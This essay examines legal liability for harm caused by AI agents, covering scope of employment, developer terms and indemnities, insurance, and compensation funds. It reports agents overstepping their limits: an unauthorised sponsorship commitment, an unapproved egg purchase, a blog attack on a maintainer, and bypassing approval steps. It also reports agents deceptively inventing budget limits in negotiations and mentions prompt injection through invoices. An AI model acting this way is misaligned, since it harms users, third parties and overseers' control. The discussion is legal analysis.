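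To decide whether an employer is liable for harm done by an employee, courts often ask whether the employee was trying, at least in part, to serve the employer. That test suits an AI agent poorly, because an agent has no personal business to pursue. The American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) offers an alternative. A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship at night, turned some valves and flooded the dry dock that held it. He was not serving the government, but the court still made it pay, because damage by sailors returning from leave was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew there. The same reasoning would cover an agent that gets around a restriction, since companies now know that agents sometimes do this.

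### What could count as the scope of an agent's work

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

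Yao would have a court examine the agent's log and ask whether the harmful step was a means to the user's goal. The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal because it would have got him into the event. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, because the user chose the result and the agent chose how to reach it. Heyneman would generally not be liable unless he had knowingly approved the means. Liability would fall on the company that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the court found no connection in the log between the user's goal and the harmful step, Yao would treat the step as a frolic, so the user would owe nothing and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

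Gervais and Nay (2026) take nearly the opposite view of broad instructions in *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics (CodeX). They argue that anyone who delegates discretion accepts the risk of how the agent will use it. On their view, a broad system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives an agent) widens the scope of employment, so the deployer is liable for more of what the agent does.

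Yao's example is a man who was asleep, while Gervais and Nay mostly discuss firms that send agents to deal with customers and suppliers. Gervais and Nay's rule is better for firms. Under Yao's, the bookkeeping firm might reduce its liability by replacing detailed instructions with "pay the bills". The comparison with contractors is also imperfect, because the victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, who often has insurance, but nobody can sue the agent. Yao relies instead on claims against companies in the chain, but a product liability claim against the developer would probably not cover lost money.

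Yao's frolic rule would also encourage deployers to argue that their agents had gone badly wrong, and the victim would then have to start again with a claim against the developer. The court would have to rely partly on the goals the agent wrote down as it worked, but a model's written reasoning does not always show what led to its actions. The test from *Bushey* would avoid much of this. A deployer would pay outsiders for the kinds of accident agents are known to cause, and could then seek to recover the money from the developer if the model was defective.

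Contracts raise a separate problem, because the other side may reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make the deal. A user can also become bound after the deal is made. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorized act may be treated as having authorized it. The organizers would have had a better claim to the full price if Heyneman had let them advertise his company as a sponsor.

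### Judging agents that have no intentions

Scope matters only if somebody has committed a wrong, and in law an AI agent cannot commit one. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging the agent's conduct against an objective standard and holding the people behind it responsible. A court would ask how a reasonable person would have acted, or presume that the agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, rather than ask what the agent meant to do.

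Ayres and Balkin's guiding principle is that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. If a human bookkeeper would have been negligent to pay an unchecked account, a firm would be liable when its agent did the same. If the agent managed a client's investments, the firm would owe the highest level of care, which the law already demands for that job. They would also hold people responsible for training or supervising an AI program carelessly, and for making one available to others when a reasonable person would know it could cause harm.

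The law sometimes requires proof of a guilty state of mind because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid lawful and valuable conduct. For example, public figures who sue for defamation in the United States must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs need no such protection, since they have no liberty to lose and fear nothing. That is true of the programs, but a company liable for every careless sentence its model writes about a politician might stop the model from discussing politicians at all. Their argument is more convincing for agents that break into computers or move money, where excessive caution would harm the public less.

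Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks ordinary tort law can handle harm done by AI agents, and criticizes scholars who assume that AI is too unpredictable for it. Herbosch argues that AI agents resemble traditional products in most respects, and that the real difficulties arise with very complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. Herbosch proposes changes to the law, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American manufacturers are strictly liable for such defects, so the victim would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. This would help people with physical injuries but probably not the bookkeeping client, who has lost only money.

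Gervais and Nay separate the question of whether an AI agent is a legal person from that of who answers for its conduct. They would treat its conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose based on five factors: how much initiative it showed, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was.

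Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In the first, agents met one obstacle after another in fifty trials. Some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, and none replaced its assigned goal with another, even when it had to give up. In the second, agents negotiated with each other a hundred times and always reached a deal. They invented budget limits and cost constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff. Gervais and Nay conclude that a company that sends an agent to negotiate can no longer call such deception unforeseeable. That seems right, although these were controlled tests that Anthropic's Claude Code largely designed and ran, so they don't show how often agents deceive people in ordinary use.

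The framework is less helpful on how to divide a loss. Gervais and Nay say responsibility should follow what developers, deployers, integrators and users each decide, but they give no rule for cases where two of them decided badly. The lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the five factors are not yet part of any recognized legal test.

### What a deployer can and cannot control

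An employer can retrain a careless employee, but the bookkeeping firm cannot retrain the model or look inside it. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) note that users may be unable to recognize a defect in an agent, or to fix one they find. This is a reason to make the company that supplied the agent pay for the harm.

However, a deployer can prevent much harm without understanding the model. Suppose the bookkeeping firm limits its agent to $50,000 of payments a day and has a person make the larger ones. If the agent's yearly chance of making a wrong payment stayed at 2 percent, the expected harm from its errors would fall from $200,000 to at most $1,000, though people would make some mistakes with the payments they handled. The developer could not easily choose that limit, because it doesn't know the size of the clients' bills.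 Similarly, employers cannot see into an employee's mind but can decide who may sign a cheque.

Negligence law already covers some of these decisions. Gabison and Xian explain that a business can be liable for choosing an agent carelessly or supervising it badly, and that the supervision required depends on the task. An agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. The client would still have to prove that the firm's checks were inadequate. Vicarious liability would remove that requirement, because the firm could be liable for an agent's substandard conduct however good its checks were.

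Since market pressure on developers is weak, a deployer that pays for a flaw in the model needs a way to recover the money from the developer. To do that, or to defend itself against a negligence claim, it needs evidence of its own conduct. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep records of permissions, approval steps, tests and monitoring, including how the agent was configured when the accident happened. A company that could prove its agent bypassed a required approval step would have a much stronger case that the model was at fault.

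### Professionals and consumers

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the court punished lawyers who filed a brief citing decisions invented by ChatGPT and kept defending it after others questioned whether the cases existed. Yao agrees that professionals must check what an AI system tells them, as a doctor must question an obviously wrong report from a specialist. But Yao would also hold the developer liable for negligent misrepresentation if the system had presented invented cases as genuine search results, with no sources or warnings. A developer that gave clear warnings would be in a stronger position, like a drug company that has properly warned the prescribing doctor.

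Consumers have less expertise and control than businesses do. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in the treatment. The driver made a choice, but it may have been only of a brand and a few settings. Gervais and Nay justify holding principals liable partly because principals usually understand their systems better than the people they deal with do. This is plausible for a bank but not for someone who asks a phone to book a gym class.

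A person who hires a plumber is not normally liable if the plumber carelessly floods the neighbours, and a consumer who gives a finished agent a harmless task is in much the same position. The company that runs the agent chose its permissions and default settings, so the law should treat that company as the deployer. The consumer would still be liable for their own carelessness, such as ignoring a clear warning, and for telling the agent to do something harmful.

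Companies might try to avoid liability by asking customers to switch on an "autonomous mode" and accept the risk. Yao thinks a specific, informed choice should increase the user's share of the blame, but a blanket permission should not excuse everything that follows. Someone who lets an agent send replies without review has not agreed to let it invent accusations against strangers. The user's consent should affect only how the user and the company share the cost, because the stranger never consented to anything.

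Some individuals have as much control over an agent as a business does. In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. According to Yao, the agent used a setup like OpenClaw, which is software for running agents over long periods. Its operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit code and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao thinks the developer might still bear most of the blame if the software allowed such posts without any review. But the operator chose to give the agent a public blog and leave it alone, so it would be wrong to treat them like an ordinary consumer.

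### Should liability move to the developer as autonomy rises?

Interface proposes sorting agents into five levels of autonomy and shifting liability to developers at the higher levels, as British law shifts responsibility for a car that drives itself. Gervais and Nay would instead make the deployer pay more as autonomy rises. They disagree because autonomy can mean what the developer made the agent able to do or what the deployer allowed it to do. For example, an agent that can plan a month of payments is no danger to a client if the firm only lets it draft them.

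Assigning a single level to a whole agent would also be too crude. The bookkeeping agent might read invoices and pay regular suppliers on its own, but ask before paying a new account. Yao's method is better here because it classifies the step that caused the harm. If the agent paid a regular supplier twice, the court would consider who had decided that such payments needed no approval.

One workable rule would require the developer to state which actions it had tested without human approval. A deployer that removed approval for any other action would bear the loss. If the agent caused harm within the tested range, or acted outside its settings, the deployer could recover the loss from the developer. A developer might protect itself by listing almost nothing, so courts would also have to consider what it had advertised. For example, a company that sells an agent to "run your accounts while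 you sleep" could not reasonably claim that it expected a person to approve every payment.

### Several agents from different developers

An AI agent can now delegate parts of a task to agents built by different companies. Srinivasan, writing on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that liability rules are still designed for a single agent with a known developer. If a coordinating agent chooses the other agents while it works, no human chose the combination. Vicarious liability is then harder to apply, because the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Product liability has a similar difficulty, since its rules on components are designed for cases where a manufacturer selected the parts in advance.

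Suppose the bookkeeping firm uses a coordinating agent from one company. That agent uses a second company's agent to read an invoice and a third company's agent to send the money. The money goes to the wrong account. To find out what went wrong, a court would need a record of each hand-off.

| What the records show | Who was probably at fault |
|---|---|
| The invoice had the right account number, but the reading agent passed on a different one | The company behind the reading agent |
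| The reading agent warned that the account was new, and the coordinating agent left the warning out | The company behind the coordinating agent |
| The payment agent sent more than the limit it had been given | The company behind the payment agent |
| An employee had switched off the limit | The bookkeeping firm |
| Each agent did its own part correctly, and each relied on another to check the account | Possibly nobody, or all of them together |

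Srinivasan wants the law to require records showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, because a log is of little use if nobody can connect the agent to a company. The identity should also include the model's version and the business the agent was working for, since the developer may not be the one running the agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, and the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published a common format for recording what agents do. But Srinivasan notes that the law does not yet require anyone to use such tools.

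Companies could lose or edit records that make them look bad. Yao proposes tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change, and would let courts count missing records against whoever controlled the logging. That would give companies a reason to keep good records before an accident, when they don't yet know whom the records will help.

Even perfect records would not settle the last case in the table. Gabison and Xian expect courts to use joint and several liability when they cannot separate the causes. Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. Gabison and Xian object that if liability falls only on the coordinating agent, nobody has a reason to improve the other agents. A rebuttable presumption mostly avoids this problem. The developer would need good records of each hand-off to shift the loss to someone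 else, and it would also have a reason to stop using unreliable agents. The client, who may not know how many agents were involved, should be able to sue the bookkeeping firm and leave it to recover from the others.

### Whom people blame

Jurors and voters may not share these legal theories. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants scored each party from 0 to 100, so a high score for one did not require a low score for another.

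| What the user did | How far the user caused the loss | How far the AI caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 |
| Told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 80 |
| Did not set the goal, and the AI chose both the goal and hacking | 48 | 78 |

People mainly blamed whoever chose to use hacking. If the AI made that choice, it hardly mattered whether it had also chosen the goal, so people do not seem to distinguish five levels of autonomy when they assign blame. When Carro and Lagnado had the AI instruct a human instead, participants always held the human more responsible than the AI.

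Another experiment added the developer. When the developer had skipped its safety tests and the AI had chosen to hack, participants considered the developer about as much a cause as the AI. They blamed the user less than before, but blamed the AI about as much as before. This suggests that jurors would not excuse a developer just because it was far from the accident. But participants were told that the developer had skipped the tests, whereas a real victim would have to prove it. None of the scenarios had a separate deployer.

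In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's score for causing the loss fell from 51 to 25, though the user's actions were the same. The comparison used a separately recruited group that was several years older on average, so the description may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that a deployer with a long chain of agents might escape some blame just because its lawyers described each agent.

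The AI itself cannot pay, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what mock jurors do with its share of the blame. In their experiment, 199 American participants each judged two of four invented accidents. In the first phase, they divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36 percent of participants blamed the AI in at least one case, and they blamed it in 25 percent of all responses.

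In the second phase, participants learned that the AI could not legally be at fault and divided the blame again. In 73 percent of the responses that had blamed the AI, participants gave some of its share to the victim, the user or both, rather than giving it all to the deployer. In the leaked manuscript case, one participant raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 percent and cut the deployer's from 40 to 30.

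The 73 percent figure rests on the assumption that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's share. That is debatable, particularly because the deployer did not contribute to two of the accidents the researchers wrote. If participants had instead scaled up everyone's share in proportion, the deployer would still have received noticeably less than expected in 27 percent of the responses. Participants also decided without hearing lawyers or talking to other jurors.

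In a third phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. Few changed their findings enough to move a party across a legal threshold. Nguyen and colleagues therefore doubt that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay, and they recommend joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would help a victim when jurors shift blame to a user with no money, but not when they shift it to the victim.

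Vicarious liability could protect the victim in both situations, because courts add an employee's share of fault to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64 percent total passed the state's 60 percent threshold for making one defendant liable for the whole loss. If courts treated AI agents the same way, the deployer would take on the AI's whole share and the victim's share would not rise. The study did not distinguish the deployer from the model developer. In the bookkeeping case, the firm would need a way to recover from the developer whatever part of the agent's share came from the model's training.

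## What happens when the liable party cannot pay or passes the cost on?

Suppose the bookkeeping client sues over a missing $10 million and wins. The losing party's insurer may pay, or a contract may require another company to pay. The losing party may also go bankrupt and leave the client with most of the loss. When a court holds an American police officer liable, the city usually pays, so the stronger party protects the weaker one. AI contracts often do the reverse, with the customer promising to protect the developer.

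### The terms developers offer

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, anyone who uses the company's agents accepts responsibility for the "actions they take". The customer must set suitable limits, review what the agent does, monitor the accounts it uses, and raise any payment errors with the bank or payment provider. Between OpenAI and the bookkeeping firm, the firm would therefore be responsible for a wrong payment even if better training of the model would have prevented it.

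Two other kinds of clause matter more once a victim has sued. The first limits what the developer owes its customer. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, since updated, capped this at what the customer had paid OpenAI over the previous twelve months, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. Under that cap, a bookkeeping firm that paid $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000 of a $10 million loss.

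The second is an indemnity. Under the same agreement, the customer had to cover outsiders' claims related to the applications it built, and the cap did not apply to that promise. The firm could get back $24,000 if the client sued it, but might have to pay the entire judgment if the client sued OpenAI over an agent the firm had built.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain a similar twelve-month cap, which applies to negligence and strict product liability even when Anthropic could have foreseen the loss. The customer's duty to indemnify Anthropic is narrower than the one in OpenAI's agreement. It covers claims related to data the customer supplied or to uses that broke Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct or violation of law. But an invoice with hidden instructions is data the customer supplied, so Anthropic could argue that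 the customer must cover a claim over prompt injection. Both developers promise to protect business customers from intellectual property claims, but not from claims that an agent lost somebody's money.

Individuals get less protection. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions the service takes on their behalf and require them to cover claims arising from those actions, including lawyers' fees. If the gym's customer sued Anthropic over a lost place on a waiting list, Anthropic could ask the agent's user to pay. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, require only businesses and organisations to cover such claims.

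| Contract | Most the developer owes the customer | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement of May 2025 | Twelve months' payments | Those related to the customer's applications, content or breaches |
| Anthropic, business terms | Twelve months' fees | Those related to the customer's data or breaches of usage rules |
| OpenAI, consumer terms | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is more | None for individuals |
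| Anthropic, consumer terms | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | Those related to the user's access or use |

Customers have even less protection with unfinished products. Google Cloud supplies its previews "as is", with no indemnity, and limits its liability for them to $25,000 or the contract's usual cap, whichever is lower. Companies often release new agents as previews, when they know least about the faults. According to an AI-written summary from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in contract terms, Google extended its customers' indemnity in October 2026 to breaches involving AI agents.

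A cap on what the developer owes its customer is easy to defend, because the firm knows how large its clients' bills are and can limit what the agent pays, while a developer that earns $24,000 a year from the firm cannot sensibly insure every transfer the firm makes. But a cap also gives the developer less reason to fix the model. In the earlier example, better training cost $40,000 and removed a 1 percent yearly risk of losing $10 million. If the most the developer can lose is a $24,000 claim from the firm, the training saves it, on average, $240 a year for each such customer.

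An indemnity can weaken the developer's incentive more, because it also covers claims that the victim brings directly against the developer. Suppose the client could sue the developer for the full $10 million. The untrained model would then cost the developer $100,000 a year on average, so the developer would pay for the training. If a deployer with plenty of money has promised to reimburse the developer, that cost disappears. If the deployer has only $1 million, the developer still bears $9 million of any loss, or $90,000 a year on average, and the training is still worthwhile. The indemnity therefore weakens the developer's incentive most when the deployer is rich. Rich deployers can at least negotiate, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms and could lose their whole business over a fault they had no means of finding.

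### Rules against passing the cost on

Sellers of physical goods once relied on similar disclaimers. Courts rejected them when they adopted strict product liability, but software companies still use them, as Dean Ball recounts in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. In a 1960 New Jersey case, a new car's steering failed and the buyer's wife was hurt. The sales contract limited the carmaker's duty to replacing defective parts, and the court refused to enforce that limit. Under California law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's American contracts, courts already refuse to enforce terms that excuse fraud or deliberate injury, but businesses can generally limit their liability to each other for ordinary negligence.

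The EU's new product liability directive forbids a company to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, whether by contract or under national law. In the frozen pipe case, the Italian company could not use its terms to cap what it owed for the ruined furniture. But the directive mostly leaves companies free to decide among themselves who finally pays, so the American developer could still make the Italian company promise to reimburse it. The neighbour would be compensated as long as one of the two could pay, but the loss might fall on the Italian company, which cannot retrain the model.

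The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate, would also regulate the contract between the developer and the deployer. A developer could not enforce a term that waives the deployer's rights, restricts where or how it can bring a claim, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the bill covers. The same rule would apply to terms that consumers accept. Courts would have to decide what is unreasonable. A $24,000 cap on a $10 million loss looks unreasonable for a small firm that clicked "I agree", but a judge might uphold it against a bank whose lawyers negotiated it. This section of the bill doesn't mention indemnities, so developers could argue that deployers must still reimburse them.

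Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would close that gap. It would void any contract term that makes another company in the chain indemnify the developer of a highly capable model for liability under the bill, even if the parties signed it after the accident. It would also void terms that limit claims under the bill. A deployer that paid the victim could recover a share from the developer based on how much of the harm each caused. The institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the strict liability bill for disasters, contains much the same bans.

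The bans apply only to liability that the bills create, so a developer could still use a contract to pass on an ordinary negligence claim. The product liability bill also relies on each state's existing law, which usually does not compensate purely financial loss, so the bookkeeping client might gain nothing from it. The bill would also make deployers and distributors jointly and severally liable where their conduct helped to cause the harm, so a small deployer could have to pay the whole judgment first. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary for legislators, says instead that liability would fall only on the developers of the most advanced models.

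A total ban on indemnities would go too far, because some improve safety. If the bookkeeping firm removed an approval step against the developer's advice, a promise to cover any resulting claims against the developer would give the firm a reason to restore the step. An indemnity is harmful when it makes the deployer pay for the developer's own fault.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws on work by Weil to describe a compromise. Audited developers would be immune from claims by customers who chose to use the product, but outsiders could still sue them. This respects bargains between businesses without binding people who had no part in them. It would do much more to protect outsiders than to change developers' behaviour, unless the law also stopped developers from recovering those damages from their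 customers.

### When the developer is missing or bankrupt

Banning an indemnity does not help the victim if the developer has no money or cannot be brought to court. Suppose the bookkeeping firm had built its agent on a free model from a foreign company that has since closed. The AI LEAD Act would let the client sue the firm in the developer's place. The firm would owe whatever the developer would have owed, and could then seek that money and its legal costs from the developer. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss the firm from the case on request, unless the firm had substantially modified the product or deliberately misused it.

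Some product liability lawyers see this as part of a wider trend. In December 2025, Lanphear, of the law firm Reed Smith, compared it with the EU's extension of liability along the supply chain, though she thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form. The bill would also make foreign developers appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. This should make it easier to sue them but would not guarantee that they had money to pay.

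This rule helps the victim only to the extent that the deployer can pay. The German state can take on an official's liability because a treasury can nearly always pay. A bookkeeping firm that had $1 million and owed its client $10 million would leave the client $9 million short, and the firm's right to recover the money from a bankrupt developer would be worth very little.

The client would also have to prove that the developer had been careless or its model defective, and the evidence might have been lost with the developer, because the firm never had the training records. The bill lets courts infer a defect in some cases if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. Lanphear doubts that this will be easy to apply to AI, because a model's results vary so much with its setting and instructions that it is hard to call any of them ordinary.

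The rule could still make agents safer before an accident. A deployer that may have to pay in its developer's place has a reason to choose a developer with assets, insurance and a presence in the country. That would favour large developers over small ones and over free models, including some that are safe.

### Insurance for AI agents

A business's existing insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Many older policies don't mention AI, so the insurer and the customer may disagree after an accident about whether it is covered. Some insurers are now explicitly excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators in 2025 to approve their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plan to use them.

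General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it would rarely have covered a misdirected payment anyway. A bookkeeper relies on professional liability insurance, which covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in the work. Berkley wrote its exclusion partly for such policies, and it applies to almost any use of AI. A firm could renew its policy without reading it closely and later find that it no longer covers mistakes by the agent that does most of the firm's work.

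Insurers worry about many customers suffering the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 bookkeeping firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 0.5 percent chance of making a full claim in any year. The insurer expects to pay five claims a year, or $5 million. If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, it will almost never have to pay more than 20 in a year. But if all the firms use the same model, a newly discovered way to deceive it could lead to 200 full claims in a week, which would cost the insurer $200 million.

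Specialist insurers offer some of the missing cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs worse than in earlier tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. Its auditors look for problems such as leaked data, invented information and unauthorized actions, and the results help determine the terms of the insurance.

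An insurer that tests an agent will also want to know when the agent changes, because the developer may replace the model several times a year and each replacement can make the earlier tests less reliable. Logs, spending limits and approval steps matter too, because they let the insurer see and restrict what the agent does between tests.

The early specialist insurance policies offered at most tens of millions of dollars, which would be enough for the bookkeeping firm but not for a developer whose model caused thousands of losses. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would begin to apply at $1 billion in property damage, more than three times that amount.

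### When insurance makes agents safer

Insurance pays victims even if the firm has few assets. Its effect on safety depends on whether the premium reflects the firm's risk. Suppose the bookkeeping firm has $1 million and is strictly liable to its client for losses of $10 million. An approval step costs $20,000 a year and would cut the yearly risk of those losses from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| The firm's insurance | What the approval step saves the firm each year | Does the firm pay for it? |
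|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000, because the firm can lose only $1 million | No |
| Full cover at the same price for every firm | Nothing | No |
| Full cover at a price that follows the risk | $50,000 | Yes |

Full cover at a flat premium is the worst of the three for safety, because the firm no longer loses anything when its agent makes a mistake. The insurer can reduce this problem by making the firm pay the first part of every claim. A premium that varies with the firm's risk works much better, and also overcomes the judgment-proof problem.

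The insurer has to know whether the approval step exists and whether employees use it to charge the right price. The firm is $30,000 a year better off after paying for the step, so an audit that cost more than that would use up the whole gain. Insurers tend to rely on questionnaires for small customers, but a careless firm can give inaccurate answers. Insurers might do better to audit a popular agent once and then ask each customer only about its settings.

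Insurers have changed customers' behaviour before. In the early 2020s, after heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Insurers of small American police forces obtained specific reforms by threatening to withdraw cover. But an insurer trying to win customers in a new market may be reluctant to impose conditions that its rivals don't. It also has little reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim, such as the lost place at the gym.

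An insurer with 200 similar claims can also trace them to the same model, which no single customer could do. After paying a claim, an insurer can normally pursue whoever caused the loss, using its customer's rights, but these are subject to the contract the customer signed. If each firm had accepted a $24,000 cap, the insurer could recover from the developer at most $4.8 million of the $200 million it paid out. The caps therefore weaken the only party in the chain with both the evidence and the money to make a developer pay for a repeated fault.

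### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear scheme

A disaster could cost more than any developer owns. The largest AI companies have enormous market values, but those values depend on future profits and would probably collapse if their models caused a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would make developers strictly liable without requiring them to hold insurance or reserves, so victims of the worst accidents might win judgments that the developers couldn't pay.

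A legislature could require developers to buy insurance before releasing an advanced model, as most countries require of drivers. Victims would be sure of compensation up to the insured amount. An insurer could also refuse to cover a dangerous model, which would keep it off the market. But the required amount would be hard to set. No insurer would offer unlimited cover, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a price. A requirement of $100 billion might in effect ban new models, while one of $100 million would leave a developer with as little financial reason as before to prevent the largest disasters.

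The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible loss from a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from the rest. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which it extended in 2024 until the end of 2065. The scheme now pays for an accident in layers:

- The operator of a large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance for each site.
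- If the damage is greater, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million.
- With more than 90 reactors in the scheme, these layers provide about $16 billion. Beyond that the companies' liability ends, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

The money covers anyone legally responsible for the accident, including the companies that built the reactor, so victims can be paid without working out whose component failed. In the most serious accidents, operators must also give up several defences, and victims don't have to prove carelessness.

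The second layer gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up a joint institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. The Act was not their only reason, because they also feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power and lead the government to close their plants. AI developers might fear a similar reaction.

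The cap is the scheme's main weakness. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. An American accident of that size would cost several times the $16 billion cap, and taxpayers or victims would bear the excess. Because operators do not pay for harm above the cap, the scheme also gives them too little reason to prevent it.

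Trout has recommended a version of this scheme for AI, with strict but limited liability for developers and compulsory insurance. There are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. If eight of them shared a $16 billion layer, each would owe $2 billion, which the largest could afford but a newer company might not. The developers would also have to let rivals or a joint body inspect their models, although the designs are among their most valuable secrets. A disaster that made investors abandon the AI industry could leave all the companies unable to contribute when victims needed the money. Collecting part of the money in advance would reduce that risk.

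### Punitive damages before the disaster

Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay for catastrophic risk while they still can. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would drop that requirement, so even careful developers would have to pay.

In the earlier example, the award came to $10 billion for an accident that did $100 million of harm. A large developer would have a strong reason to avoid such a bill, but a small one would go bankrupt long before it had paid, so Weil's proposal does not solve the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance might not help either, because California and New York do not let insurers cover punitive damages. That rule keeps the penalty on the company that took the risk, but it also limits what the company can pay to its own assets.

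Under the proposal, people hurt in the smaller accident would receive 100 times their loss, but the victims of an actual catastrophe might get nothing. Legislators could put most of the award into a compensation fund. Georgia already takes 75 percent of punitive damages in product liability cases for the state, and the same share of this award would put $7.5 billion in the fund. Such large awards would also give developers more reason to hide near misses.

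### Funds that pay without asking who was at fault

A no-fault fund pays victims without a lawsuit. The claimant shows only that a covered kind of harm occurred, and a schedule sets the payment. Haykel gives several American precedents, including the vaccine injury programme, which has paid out more than $4 billion in industry money since the 1980s. For AI agents, he suggests starting with a small trial, such as a fund for unauthorized payments above a minimum size. Such a fund might have compensated the bookkeeping client, but the minimum would probably have excluded the journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission in 2025.

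The fund's managers would need good data on how often agents cause harm, which nobody has yet collected. Without it, they could easily charge companies too much or run out of money. Haykel therefore recommends a national system for reporting AI incidents. He also warns that a fund can make companies careless, and that the safest developers may leave if membership is voluntary.

Suppose two developers' agents make the same number of payments, and each error costs $1,000. One agent makes an error in every 10,000 payments and the other in every 50,000, so the fair charges are 10 cents and 2 cents a payment. If the fund charged both developers 6 cents, it would have enough money, but neither could lower its bill by making its agent more accurate. The safer developer would leave if it could, and the fund would then have to charge the other 10 cents. Compulsory membership would keep both in the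 fund, but the fund would reward the safer developer only if it based charges on each agent's record.

A fund can also compensate victims while keeping liability as a second step. Haykel points to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates people when the company responsible for a spill cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from that company. He also mentions no-fault car insurance, which operates in twelve US states and typically lets people with severe injuries sue. The EU's product directive allows member states to create funds, preferably without public money, to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent or no company can be held liable.

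The oil spill model suits AI agents better than a fund that ends all claims. The fund would pay the client quickly and could afford technical experts to find out whether the developer or the bookkeeping firm was at fault. Legislators would have to give the fund its own right to recover from the developer. If it could use only the firm's rights, the $24,000 cap would apply to the fund too.
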